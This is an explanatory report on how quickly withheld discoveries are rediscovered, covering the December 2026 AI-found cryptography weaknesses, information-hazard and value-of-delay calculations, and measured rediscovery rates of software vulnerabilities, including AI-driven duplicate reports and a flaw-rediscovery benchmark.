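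The announcement also makes success worth much less to the follower. A successful follower gains 2 units of profit if the leader has nothing, but an average of only 0.375 if the leader has the technology, by sometimes avoiding a licence fee. With the model's other numbers, and if the follower infers nothing from silence, an announcement makes it cancel its project when τ is below about 0.64 and start one when τ is above about 0.78. Between those values, the follower does not invest, whether or not the leader makes an announcement.

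They compare these predictions with 1,797 US press releases about patent applications from 2015 to 2021. Firms were less likely to announce applications in industries where companies described their products in similar terms. The model predicts this if similar products mean related research prospects. The data cover only the leaders' behaviour, so they do not show whether followers gave up or worked harder. Firms also have other reasons to announce. Announcements were more common in industries with many very small firms, which may use them to attract investors.

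### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI's discovery of cryptographic weaknesses was made public without the method. In the first official announcement, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The offices did not name an algorithm and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models.

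Complete silence would have made it hard to persuade anyone to replace the affected systems quickly. But potential attackers also learned from the announcement that the search was worthwhile. As the companies point out, people come to trust a cryptographic system because it survives repeated attempts to break it. The more attempts it has survived, the lower a newcomer's estimate of p is likely to be, and the more an announcement can raise it. If an attacker had put the chance that there was a weakness to find at 10%, and the value of finding one stayed the same, then by the formula the announcement would increase its discovery rate tenfold.

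That is probably too high for the most capable attackers. A state agency may already have thought a weakness likely, and it cannot quickly hire ten times as many expert mathematicians. The announcement also reduces the prize by speeding up the move to unaffected standards. Until systems have moved, though, a second finder can still use the weakness, and it may be able to read messages it recorded earlier.

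Outsiders immediately began to look for hints. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected their guesses on 4 December, before the companies' joint statement. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a source that one such curve was broken. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, another common method, were affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the guidance.

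None of these guesses is confirmed, but even an unreliable hint could help an attacker. Suppose an attacker divides its effort among ten equally plausible targets and has a discovery rate of 0.1 a year. A hint then leads it to search only two of them. Its rate rises to 0.5 a year if the hint is right and falls to zero if the hint is wrong. If the hint has a 70% chance of being right, the attacker's chance of success within two years rises from 18% to 44%.

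Official advice to defenders can therefore reveal part of a secret. An instruction to replace one algorithm sooner than another helps both defenders and attackers because it suggests which algorithm is weaker.

### What two finders show about the rediscovery rate

Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which seems to be evidence that others will find them soon. The strength of that evidence depends on several things the companies have not disclosed.

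If the companies found the same weakness, which they have not confirmed, the time between the two discoveries would give an estimate of the second company's discovery rate. A gap of one month suggests a rate of about 12 a year, and a gap of one year suggests about 1 a year. The estimate requires both discovery dates and would still be rough, because a 95% confidence interval based on a single gap runs from about one fortieth of the estimate to 3.7 times it.

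If the companies found different weaknesses, neither is known to have been rediscovered, but attackers could still benefit from having more to find. If each of two weaknesses has an illustrative rediscovery rate of 0.1 a year, the median wait until someone finds at least one is 3.5 years, compared with 6.9 years for a single weakness.

The number of unsuccessful searchers is also unknown. If only two laboratories searched for six months each and both succeeded, the estimated rate is about 2 discoveries a year per laboratory. If ten searched for six months each and only two succeeded, the estimate falls to 0.4. Laboratories rarely announce that they tried to break a cryptographic system and failed, so the public record makes success look more common than it is.

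Earlier finders may also have kept quiet. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and notes that only people with access to classified information can say. If it did, the companies only rediscovered them, and the NSA may have kept its discovery secret for years. We can infer little from the agency's past silence, since it would probably have stayed silent whether or not it knew.

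The largest difficulty is that both companies were testing unreleased models, probably among the most capable in the world. The discoveries may have come close together because both companies gained the necessary ability at about the same time. If so, the two successes would be much weaker evidence about others than about laboratories with comparable models.

Suppose a laboratory with such a model finds the weakness at a rate of 2 a year, and one without it at a rate of 0.01. If a rival will obtain a comparable model in one year, its median time to discovery is about 16 months. Applying the companies' rate to the rival from the start would give 4 months, and ignoring the coming model would give 69 years. The rival spends 12 of the 16 months without the model, so knowing how far behind it is may improve the estimate more than knowing the companies' exact discovery dates.

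The companies can influence that time to some extent. They say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures could slow outsiders who depend on those models, but not a laboratory that builds its own.

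## When delay reduces harm: the information-hazard calculation

The models described so far estimate how long a withheld discovery stays secret, but not whether the delay does any good. That depends on what people would do with the discovery and which of them would soon have found it anyway.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk of harm that arises when true information spreads or might spread. The harm can come from detailed data, such as a weapon's blueprint, from a general idea, or from attention drawn to something already public. Bostrom lists possible harms without weighing them against benefits, and adds that ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. A finding can therefore be an information hazard and still be worth publishing, because the term covers any risk of harm, even when the expected benefits are larger. Convergence Analysis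 makes this point in the comments on *What are information hazards?*

A discoverer also has to consider counterfactual rarity, meaning how few other people already have the information or would soon get it anyway. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, summarises a rule of thumb that if a powerful finding is rare, it may be worth controlling the information. If it is not rare, controlling what people do with it makes more sense, as when governments restrict the building of nuclear weapons instead of trying to hide how they work. The rediscovery rate measures part of this rarity. A finding that others would make at a rate of 0.05 a year is much rarer than one they would make at 2 a year.

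### The value of a delay

Suppose that once a finding spreads it causes harm worth H a year and brings benefits worth B a year, and that both continue indefinitely. Withholding it postpones both. After others obtain it, the world is the same as if the discoverer had published, so the only difference is in the years between. Withholding is then worth

(H − B) × expected delay − cost of secrecy.

If others could use a published result at once and the rediscovery rate is a constant r, the expected delay is 1/r. (If they would need time to absorb it, the delay is shorter, as in the first section.)

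Suppose a finding would cause $10 million of harm and bring $6 million of benefits each year, and keeping it secret has a one-off cost of $3 million. At a rediscovery rate of 0.4 a year, the expected delay is 2.5 years, so withholding avoids $10 million of net harm and is worth $7 million after the cost of secrecy. At a rate of 2 a year, the expected delay is only six months, and withholding loses $1 million. Withholding breaks even when the rate equals the net annual harm (H − B) divided by the cost of secrecy, which is 1.33 a year here, or an expected delay of nine months.

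The rediscovery rate affects how much withholding gains or loses, but not the sign of H − B. If the harm were $6 million and the benefits $10 million, withholding would lose money at any rediscovery rate. The loss would be $13 million at a rate of 0.4 and $5 million at a rate of 2. Rapid rediscovery therefore limits both the damage from mistaken secrecy and the gains from justified secrecy.

The rate r at which others would make the discovery affects whether secrecy is worth its cost only if part of that cost is fixed. If secrecy instead costs $1 million for each year it lasts, withholding is worth (10 − 6 − 1)/r million dollars, which is positive however fast others search. Guards and access controls are mostly yearly costs. Setting up a secure facility, or losing a collaborator who refuses to work in secret, is closer to a one-off cost.

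The harms of secrecy are easy to underestimate because some fall on people outside the project. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that secrecy encourages corruption. According to Nonlinear's summaries, secrecy also cuts a project off from outside experts who might notice its mistakes.

### Delaying some people more than others

The formula uses a single delay for everyone, but the people who would cause the harm and the people who would bring the benefits may obtain the finding at different speeds. If potential attackers obtain it at rate a and defenders at rate d, withholding is worth H/a − B/d before subtracting the cost of secrecy, so changing the rates can change the sign.

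| Attackers' rate per year | Defenders' rate per year | Harm avoided | Benefits lost | Value of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $20 million | $12 million | $8 million |
| 2 | 0.5 | $5 million | $12 million | −$7 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | $20 million | $3 million | $17 million |

The table uses the same $10 million of harm and $6 million of benefits a year. If the defenders' rate is 0.5 a year, withholding does good only when the attackers' rate is below 0.83.

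In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) derives a threshold of this kind for releasing AI models. In a simplified version of the model, faster access by sophisticated attackers always strengthens the case for open release, so there is at most one access rate above which release is better than restriction. There may be no such rate, for example if release would let very many less capable people cause harm. Commey's rates include theft, leaks and rival releases as well as independent development, so they are higher than rediscovery rates alone.

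Commey also compares four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent restriction is best in 25% of the cases where sophisticated attackers are slowest to find a substitute and 13% of those where they are fastest. It is best in 2.5% of the cases with the least misuse by less capable people and 38% of those with the most. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, but they suggest that a discoverer who considers only its most capable adversary can overlook the larger part of the problem.

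*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction for biosecurity. It argues that when potential misusers are few and highly sophisticated, people can widely share a finding that is easy to rediscover, because those misusers probably know it already or soon will, and others may benefit from it. Publishing such a finding can be risky when potential misusers are numerous and unsophisticated, because many of them would never have reached it on their own.

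Suppose a capable group would make a discovery at a rate of 0.5 a year and a less capable one at 0.01. Over the next five years, publication would give the capable group an average of 1.8 extra years with the finding, and the less capable group 4.9. The larger gain matters only if the less capable group could use the finding. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore expect publication to make the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a finding but not discover it.

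Lewis and colleagues add that a dangerous project often needs several pieces of information, and that the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. That piece usually also has the lowest rediscovery rate, so withholding it gives the longest delay. A finding that is harmless today may become dangerous once a technique it depends on gets cheaper.

Withholding can also slow the people who would protect against the harm. Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which researchers reported a new toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing treatment worked. This severely limited how many groups could look for a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples, they found that an existing treatment did work. Secrecy had delayed correcting the mistake about how dangerous the finding was.

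### A race against a fix

The value-of-delay formula assumes that harm continues indefinitely once it starts. If the harm would instead last three years, until people adapted, a two-year delay would only move those three years later. The delay would then do good if someone used it to prepare.

The rediscovery rate then matters directly. If a fix takes F years and the rediscovery rate is constant, the chance that rediscovery comes before the fix is

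1 − exp(−rF).

| Rediscovery rate per year (illustrative) | Before a six-month fix | Before a three-year fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 59% |
| 1 | 39% | 95% |

At a rediscovery rate of 0.3 a year, a discoverer that can arrange a fix within six months will probably finish before someone else makes the same discovery, and one that needs three years probably won't. Anthropic and OpenAI face this kind of race while computer systems move away from the cryptography that the two companies found to be weak.

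Fixes do not take a known time either. If the fix is itself a random event with rate μ, the chance that it comes before rediscovery is μ/(μ + r). Commey extends this to a discoverer that gives selected defenders a head start and then publishes after τ years. The chance that they finish before both the attackers and the publication is

μ/(μ + r) × (1 − exp(−(μ + r)τ)).

If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start works 11% of the time. Extending it indefinitely barely helps, because the defenders are so much slower than the attackers. Only faster defenders or slower attackers would improve the odds much.

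How long a fix takes varies greatly between fields. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Security researchers have measured how often others find such flaws in the meantime. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete fix was to replace the lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to be even harder to fix, because they exploit useful social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

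Publication may also speed up the fix, by bringing in people whom the discoverer would not have known to ask. This makes the choice depend on the rediscovery rate even if everyone agrees that the finding is harmful. Suppose defenders would need six months after publication but three years in secret, and that attackers use the finding as soon as they have it. Publication exposes people to attack for six months. Secrecy exposes them for

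F − (1 − exp(−rF))/r

years on average, with F equal to 3. At a rediscovery rate of 0.1 a year, that is about five months, so secrecy is slightly better. At 0.3 a year it is about a year, and publication is better. The balance tips at about 0.125 a year.

A discoverer might get both advantages by privately telling the people best able to make the fix. This works well when one company can repair the problem for all its users, but less well when thousands of organisations have to act, since telling them all is close to publishing.

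### What the rediscoverer does next

Publication can come much later than rediscovery, because a rediscoverer may also keep quiet. If finders appear at a constant rate r and each independently publishes with probability p, publications occur at rate pr.

At a rediscovery rate of 0.3 a year, the median wait for the first rediscovery is 2.3 years. If one finder in ten publishes, the median wait for publication is 23 years, and on average nine finders will have kept quiet before someone publishes. These figures assume there are enough searchers that the rate does not fall as some of them succeed.

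The delay in the value formula should therefore run until harm begins. Suppose that, of those who rediscover a finding, 20% publish it, 10% misuse it in secret and 70% do neither. If the rediscovery rate is 0.3 a year, harm begins at 30% of that rate, or 0.09 a year. The expected delay is then 11 years for harm, compared with 3.3 years for rediscovery. The chance that harm begins before a three-year fix is 24%, compared with 59% for rediscovery. If the only searchers are hostile intelligence agencies, harm begins at the full rediscovery rate.

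The chance of publication also depends on how many people hold the secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous finding. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each makes some error in judging it. The person who most overestimates the benefits will act even if all the others hold back. If each of N people mistakenly decides to publish with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is

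1 − (1 − p)^N.

In one example, an action does one unit of harm, and each person's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is beneficial. With five people, the chance that at least one acts is 58%, even though nobody is reckless or selfish.

The number of finders, N, grows as others rediscover a withheld discovery. Suppose N after t years follows a Poisson distribution with mean rt, where r is the yearly rediscovery rate, and each finder publishes with probability p. Averaging the curse formula over N then gives a publication probability of 1 − exp(−prt), the same as if publication occurred at a constant rate pr. With r = 0.3 and p = 0.16, the chance of publication within ten years is 38%.

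People who make a discovery may be less cautious than the average expert. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who think an action is a bad idea may never develop the ability to carry it out. Researchers who think a discovery would be dangerous may likewise stay out of the search, so those who succeed will tend to see less danger. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, raises a similar concern about one scientist in a hundred pursuing research that should be left alone.

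A later finder may have different intentions, as happened with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was itself harmful. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether publication was a mistake.

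"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that holders of a secret discuss it, vote on it or defer to an institution. Separate finders usually do not know of one another, and trying to find out could reveal the secret, but they can still demand stronger evidence before publishing. In one version of the paper's model, someone deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value of acting is above zero. The threshold should rise to 0.54 units with two people and to 1 unit with four. A discoverer could use the rediscovery rate to estimate how many others are silently holding the secret, and set a threshold accordingly.

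One objection is that this advice would have stopped many useful dissidents. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed the leak. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that a vote could include people outside the group that holds the secret.

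### "Someone will find it anyway"

People who favour disclosure often argue that others will soon make the discovery. This argument is strongest when the likely finders are attackers who are close to success and defenders would not make the discovery without help, because secrecy then mainly delays the defenders. A careful discoverer may also be able to publish a warning without the details that a less careful one would include. One post that Nonlinear summarises makes this point, arguing that speakers less interested in preventing risks will soon suggest some ideas anyway.

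Even if others will eventually make the same discovery, they could make it next week or in twenty years. At a rediscovery rate as high as 1 a year, a fix that takes six months still has a 61% chance of being finished first. Nonlinear quotes a reply conceding that a careful discloser might sometimes want to get ahead of a reckless one, but only when the careful discloser knows that the reckless disclosure is imminent.

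The argument also tends to assume that all adversaries are as capable as the best one. After OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and released a version to show that withholding was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply to such arguments that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, many of whom have less talent and computing power. The students also knew that GPT-2 existed and what it could do, so their success is better evidence about how easily people can replicate a known system than about how soon they would have had the idea.

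Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ignore the prospect that another group will publish soon and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten laboratories hold the same secret and each publishes because it expects the others to, their prediction comes true only because they all believed it. This is a good rule for a journal or professional body, whose policy can change what many researchers do. It is less convincing for a lone discoverer who cannot influence anyone else. If another group will publish next week, withholding delays publication by a week, whatever the field ought to have done.

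A discoverer that is unsure whether a finding would do harm has another reason to wait, because it can publish later but cannot undo publication. Suppose release is equally likely to do $10 million of net harm or $10 million of net good a year, and a year of study would show which. Publishing immediately has an expected value of zero. Withholding for a year, and continuing only if the finding proves harmful, is worth about $12 million if others would publish at a rate of 0.3 a year. At a rate of 3 a year, it is worth only about $80,000, because the finding would probably be public before the study ended.

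That gain comes entirely from the study. Similarly, in the model of AI development pauses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month's pause is worthwhile if the knowledge gained reduces later danger by more than waiting adds, and a pause that produces no useful knowledge only increases the danger.

Beliefs about who else will succeed can also be wrong. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments, but at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom et al., set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the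 United States would use the bomb offensively.

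## Measured rediscovery of secret software vulnerabilities

The best data on rediscovery come from software security. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone misuse the computer running it. Some companies and government agencies look for such flaws, keep them secret for their own use, and record when they found each one. If someone else later reports the same flaw, the software's maker usually announces a fix. The announcement provides a second date, and its details help confirm that both parties found the same flaw. Makers also log the reports they receive, including repeat reports of the same flaw.

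Security researchers call a flaw with no public fix a zero-day. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a collision occurs when two parties independently find the same flaw.

### Secrets that have not ended yet

For their RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group whose products governments use. They used 127 exploits with a known starting date to estimate how long the underlying flaws stayed secret. By March 2016, outsiders had disclosed the flaws behind 63 of them, and the other 64 were still secret.

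The 63 completed lifetimes average about 2.3 years, judging by the report's yearly counts. This average is much too short because it leaves out every flaw that outlasted the study. Statisticians call this problem censoring, where we know only that an event had not happened by the time the record ended.

If the hazard rate is constant, the correction is to divide the number of disclosures by the total time that all the flaws, including the survivors, spent secret and under observation. Here 63 disclosures in about 434 years of secrecy give a rate of 0.145 a year and a mean lifetime of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years.

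Ablon and Bogart also estimated the survival curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, which does not assume a constant rate. The method multiplies the shares of secret flaws that survive each successive step, and counts a censored flaw only for as long as someone was observing it. Their yearly table uses a similar calculation.

| Year after the group found the flaw | Secret at the start of the year | Disclosed by outsiders | Censored | Chance of lasting to the end of the year |
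|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 127 | 26 | 5 | 79% |
| Second | 96 | 10 | 7 | 71% |
| Third | 79 | 8 | 9 | 63% |
| Fourth | 62 | 5 | 7 | 58% |
| Fifth | 50 | 6 | 10 | 50% |

In the second year, for example, the seven censored flaws count as half a flaw each, since on average they left the record halfway through. Outsiders disclosed 10 out of 92.5 flaws, so 89.2% survived the year. Multiplying this by the 79.1% that survived the first year gives 71% surviving both years.

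The median lifetime was 5.1 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Some flaws were still secret when the survival curve ended, so the mean of 6.9 years cannot be calculated from the curve alone and depends on the assumption of a constant hazard rate.

Pooling the later years suggests that the rate falls after the first year, although Ablon and Bogart considered a constant rate reasonable because the estimates for individual years are imprecise. The table's counts imply a rate of about 0.23 in the first year and 0.11 afterwards, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. The rate would be expected to fall if some flaws are much easier to find than others. With a constant rate of 0.145, a new secret would have a 13% chance of becoming public in its first year, but the actual share was 21%.

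### What the RAND figures leave out

The 63 events are public disclosures, not rediscoveries. Someone who finds a flaw may keep it for a hacking contest, sell it or use it, and Ablon and Bogart accept that some of the flaws they counted as secret may not have been. If, for example, half of all finders disclose, the rediscovery rate is 0.29 a year instead of 0.145, and the mean wait for rediscovery is 3.4 years.

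Other omissions make secrets look shorter-lived. The 127 exploits exclude 13 whose flaws were in abandoned products and 21 whose flaws disappeared when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons. A better method would count the time these flaws stayed secret before the product was abandoned or the code rewritten. If each of the 34 had added three years without a disclosure, the estimated rate would fall from 0.145 to 0.12. The supplier also held back 20 to 30 exploits, most of them recent, because of current operations. Those were probably still secret, so including them would lower the rate further.

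The sample is hard to check. Ablon and Bogart do not name the group or publish its records, and they do not explain how it chose which flaws to withhold from the study or whether it shared all the others it had found. The group's staff may specialise in certain kinds of flaw. The group also had a commercial interest in the result, since evidence that collisions are rare helps to justify the trade in secret flaws, and a company whose records showed more collisions could have refused to share them. The report does not discuss this conflict of interest. The 6.9-year estimate is therefore a fair description of these flaws, but weak evidence about anyone else's.

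Governments mostly want to know whether their adversaries hold the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart had no data on that, so they used public disclosures as a stand-in, which they call a weak assumption. Two secretive groups might find the same flaws more often than a secretive group and the public would, because secretive groups want similar flaws and use similar methods. They might also do so less often, because each stops looking once it has the few flaws it needs in a product.

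Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant differences in how long flaws lasted across types of flaw, operating systems or types of exploit. Flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, had an estimated mean lifetime of 6.5 years, compared with 6.9 years for those in closed-source programs. With only 63 disclosures, the study could easily have missed real differences.

### Why 5.7% a year does not match 6.9 years

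The report's other well-known result is that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. To turn a share p over t years into a constant hazard rate, one uses

h = −ln(1 − p) / t.

If 5.76% of flaws are rediscovered within one year, a constant hazard rate would be 0.059 a year, which gives a mean wait of 17 years. That is more than twice the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart estimated from largely the same flaws.

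The two figures have different denominators. For the 5.76%, Ablon and Bogart used a larger stockpile of 192 flaws, divided the 14 years into one-year windows and calculated the share that became public in each. They removed flaws that had become public before the next window. The stockpile included flaws in abandoned products and flaws of unknown status, which lowered the share.

The reported figure is the median across windows, which does not show the worst years. The yearly shares had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, larger than the median. The median also depends on the length of the window. It was 0.87% for 90-day windows and zero for 30-day ones, because in most months no flaw became public. Over all 14 years the share was 40%, although that includes eight flaws that the group disclosed itself. The survival estimate is a better guide to how long one of these flaws would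 stay secret.

### Repeat reports to software makers

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public records and lists of reports from software makers instead of a private stockpile. They examined 2,679 vulnerabilities in the web browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where they also included those of medium severity. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties had reported the same flaw.

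| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a repeat report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures are revised. The first version, summarised in Herr and Schneier's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (2017), covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the share rediscovered within a year at 15% to 20%. It relied on Chrome's own "duplicate" labels, some of which marked flaws that the same person, or Google's automatic testing system, had reported more than once. For the revision, Herr and colleagues checked Chrome's duplicates by hand and included only flaws in its stable public releases. They still counted a flaw as a duplicate if both Google's testing system and an outsider had found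 it. The Chrome and Firefox shares each fell by about three percentage points.

In the first version, Herr and colleagues also combined their rates with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA held. They suggested that rediscovery of secret government flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped this calculation from the revision because nobody outside government knows how the agency's flaws differ from those in their data.

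Even the revised records miss some rediscoveries. In April 2014, Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the serious OpenSSL flaw known as Heartbleed within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years. OpenSSL's records list only Mehta as the finder, so Heartbleed is not one of the two repeats in the table.

### Bias from the fix and from easy flaws

There is little reason to report a flaw after the software's maker publishes a fix, so a repeat report usually has to arrive before then. The shares in the table therefore cover the time until the fix, which is often much less than a year. One person connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects might fix a flaw within seven days.

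This greatly affects the hazard rate. The next table shows the rates for two illustrative cases, one where makers take a year to fix every flaw and one where they take three months.

| Software | Share with a repeat report | Rate per year if fixes take a year | Rate per year if fixes take three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 10.8% | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Firefox | 14.0% | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Android | 21.9% | 0.25 | 0.99 |
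| All | 12.7% | 0.14 | 0.54 |

The timing of repeat reports suggests that the higher rates are closer to the truth for newly reported flaws. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws were reported again within a month and 9.5% within three months, but only 10.2% within a year. Repeat reports may have slowed because makers had fixed most of the flaws, because searchers had already found the easy ones, or both. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

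Looking only at flaws that two people found overstates the rediscovery rate. When two people reported the same Android flaw, the average gap between their reports was just under a month and a half. Treating that gap as the mean wait for a rediscovery would give a rate of about 8 a year, and nearly every flaw would have a second finder within a year, but 78% had no recorded second finder. Famous coincidences such as Heartbleed are misleading for the same reason, since people rarely write about flaws that only one person found.

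The flaws that anyone finds are also easier to find than average. Suppose half of a program's flaws are easy and half are hard, and that in a year a searcher has a 40% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding each hard one. The searcher will find 21% of all the flaws, and 95% of those will be easy. A second searcher will therefore find 38% of the first one's flaws in the same year. If a more skilled group held only hard flaws, the second searcher would find 2% of them.

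The repeat reports contain evidence that some flaws were more likely to be rediscovered than others. If every Chrome flaw had been equally likely to attract further reports, about 6% of those with one repeat would have had a second. The actual share was about 20%. In Firefox and Android it was about 30%, compared with an expected 7% and 12%. Some flaws also stayed unfixed for longer, which would also raise the share with a second repeat.

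### Why the two studies disagree

Herr and colleagues thought RAND's figure of 5.76% was too low compared with their own results, but the two studies measured different things. In the RAND study, Ablon and Bogart measured how long a skilled, secretive group could keep a flaw before someone else made it public. Herr and colleagues measured how often a second person reports a flaw already reported to its maker.

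People who report flaws include amateurs, professionals and the makers' own staff, and many of them use the same automatic tools. Their searches are also not fully independent. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that once a flaw in one part of a program becomes public, others rush to search the same part. Groups that search by hand for flaws useful in espionage may look in different places. Several such groups said they usually lose a flaw because programmers happen to rewrite the code, and less often because someone else finds it.

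Despite the sample's weaknesses, the RAND survival curve therefore better fits the situation of an agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. The repeat reports are more useful to a software maker that has just learned of a flaw and is deciding whether the fix can wait for a convenient time. Neither study measured how often two intelligence agencies find the same flaw.

Severity affects the comparison too. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes paying people to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws were reported more than once, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers. A rate for all flaws will tend to be higher than a rate for the ones most valuable to an attacker.

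### Duplicate reports in 2026

Both studies predate AI tools that can find flaws in real programs. In 2026, software maintainers began to describe more frequent collisions, particularly during embargoes, when they keep a reported flaw secret while preparing a fix.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups using AI tools were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the same discussion that the project receives more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. Bagnall added that the invalid reports all seemed to be wrong in different ways.

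Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, made a similar complaint in May. He said the kernel's security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). He gave no numbers, and some of the duplicate reports may concern bugs that are not real security flaws.

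A third is a high share for so short a period. If Samba's embargoes lasted 90 days, for example, that share would correspond to a rediscovery rate of 1.6 a year and a mean wait of about seven months. If they lasted 30 days, the rate would be 4.9 a year and the mean wait about two and a half months. Both waits are much shorter than the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart estimated.

This does not show that the rate has risen by a factor of ten or more. Bagnall's figure is one developer's impression, and it covers all valid security bugs, not just severe ones. Bugcrowd's less severe flaws already had repeat rates of 26% to 28% in 2017. The rate for Samba would also fall over time if the remaining two thirds are harder to find. Still, three maintainers of different software describe the same change, and the reason they give is plausible. People who run the same AI tool on the same code are highly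 correlated searchers, so when one finds a bug, another is likely to find it too.

In a contrary message, a sales account for an AI vendor said it had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate. Bachmeyer (2026) quotes the message in a reply but trusts the maintainers more, noting that many no longer answer reports they consider worthless.

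The vendor's experience would be informative if the project had answered all twelve reports. If a third of flaws receive two reports, and only the later reporter hears about the duplication, one report in four comes back as a duplicate, and the chance that none of twelve does is about 3%. If only 12.7% of flaws receive two reports, that chance is 24%. Twelve replies that reported no duplicates would therefore suggest that this project had fewer collisions than Samba, but unanswered reports are very weak evidence of that.

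The maintainers disagree about what to do. Bachmeyer argued that people should treat any flaw found with AI as already public, since someone else could find it by asking a similar question, so an embargo would delay the fix without keeping attackers away. Bagnall sees a reason to keep coordinating fixes, which is that AI tools also make it easier to work out an attack from a published fix, so it matters more that everyone can install the fix at the same time. A shorter embargo makes it less likely that someone else will rediscover the flaw before the fix is published, but it may leave some users exposed when the fix appears.

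### Asking AI models to find known flaws again

Duplicate reports show that collisions happen but not how many people searched and failed. Benchmarks also count the failures. Researchers give an AI model an old version of a program that contains a known flaw, without describing the flaw, and see whether the model finds it.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, inexpensive models on 95 flaws in eight open-source projects. The researchers work with AISLE, a company whose AI system had originally found all 95. Each model reviewed the code four times, both with and without a security briefing it had written for itself beforehand. Another AI model judged the answers and accepted one only if it identified the same piece of code, cause, attack conditions and consequences.

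The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in its four passes. Together, the ten models found 84 in their forty passes with the briefing. Twenty-one flaws were found by all ten models, and eleven by none. The programming language made a large difference. The best result was 24 out of 24 for flaws in JavaScript, but 28 out of 45 for flaws in C, the language of much basic internet software.

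Repeating a search helped less than it would have if all flaws were equally difficult and the passes were independent. Under those assumptions, a model that found half the flaws in one pass would find 94% in four, but the best model found 68%. One pass by each of the four leading models would find 68 flaws on average, slightly more than the best model found in four passes. Searchers with different tools are therefore somewhat more likely to rediscover a withheld flaw than the same number of searchers who all use the same tool.

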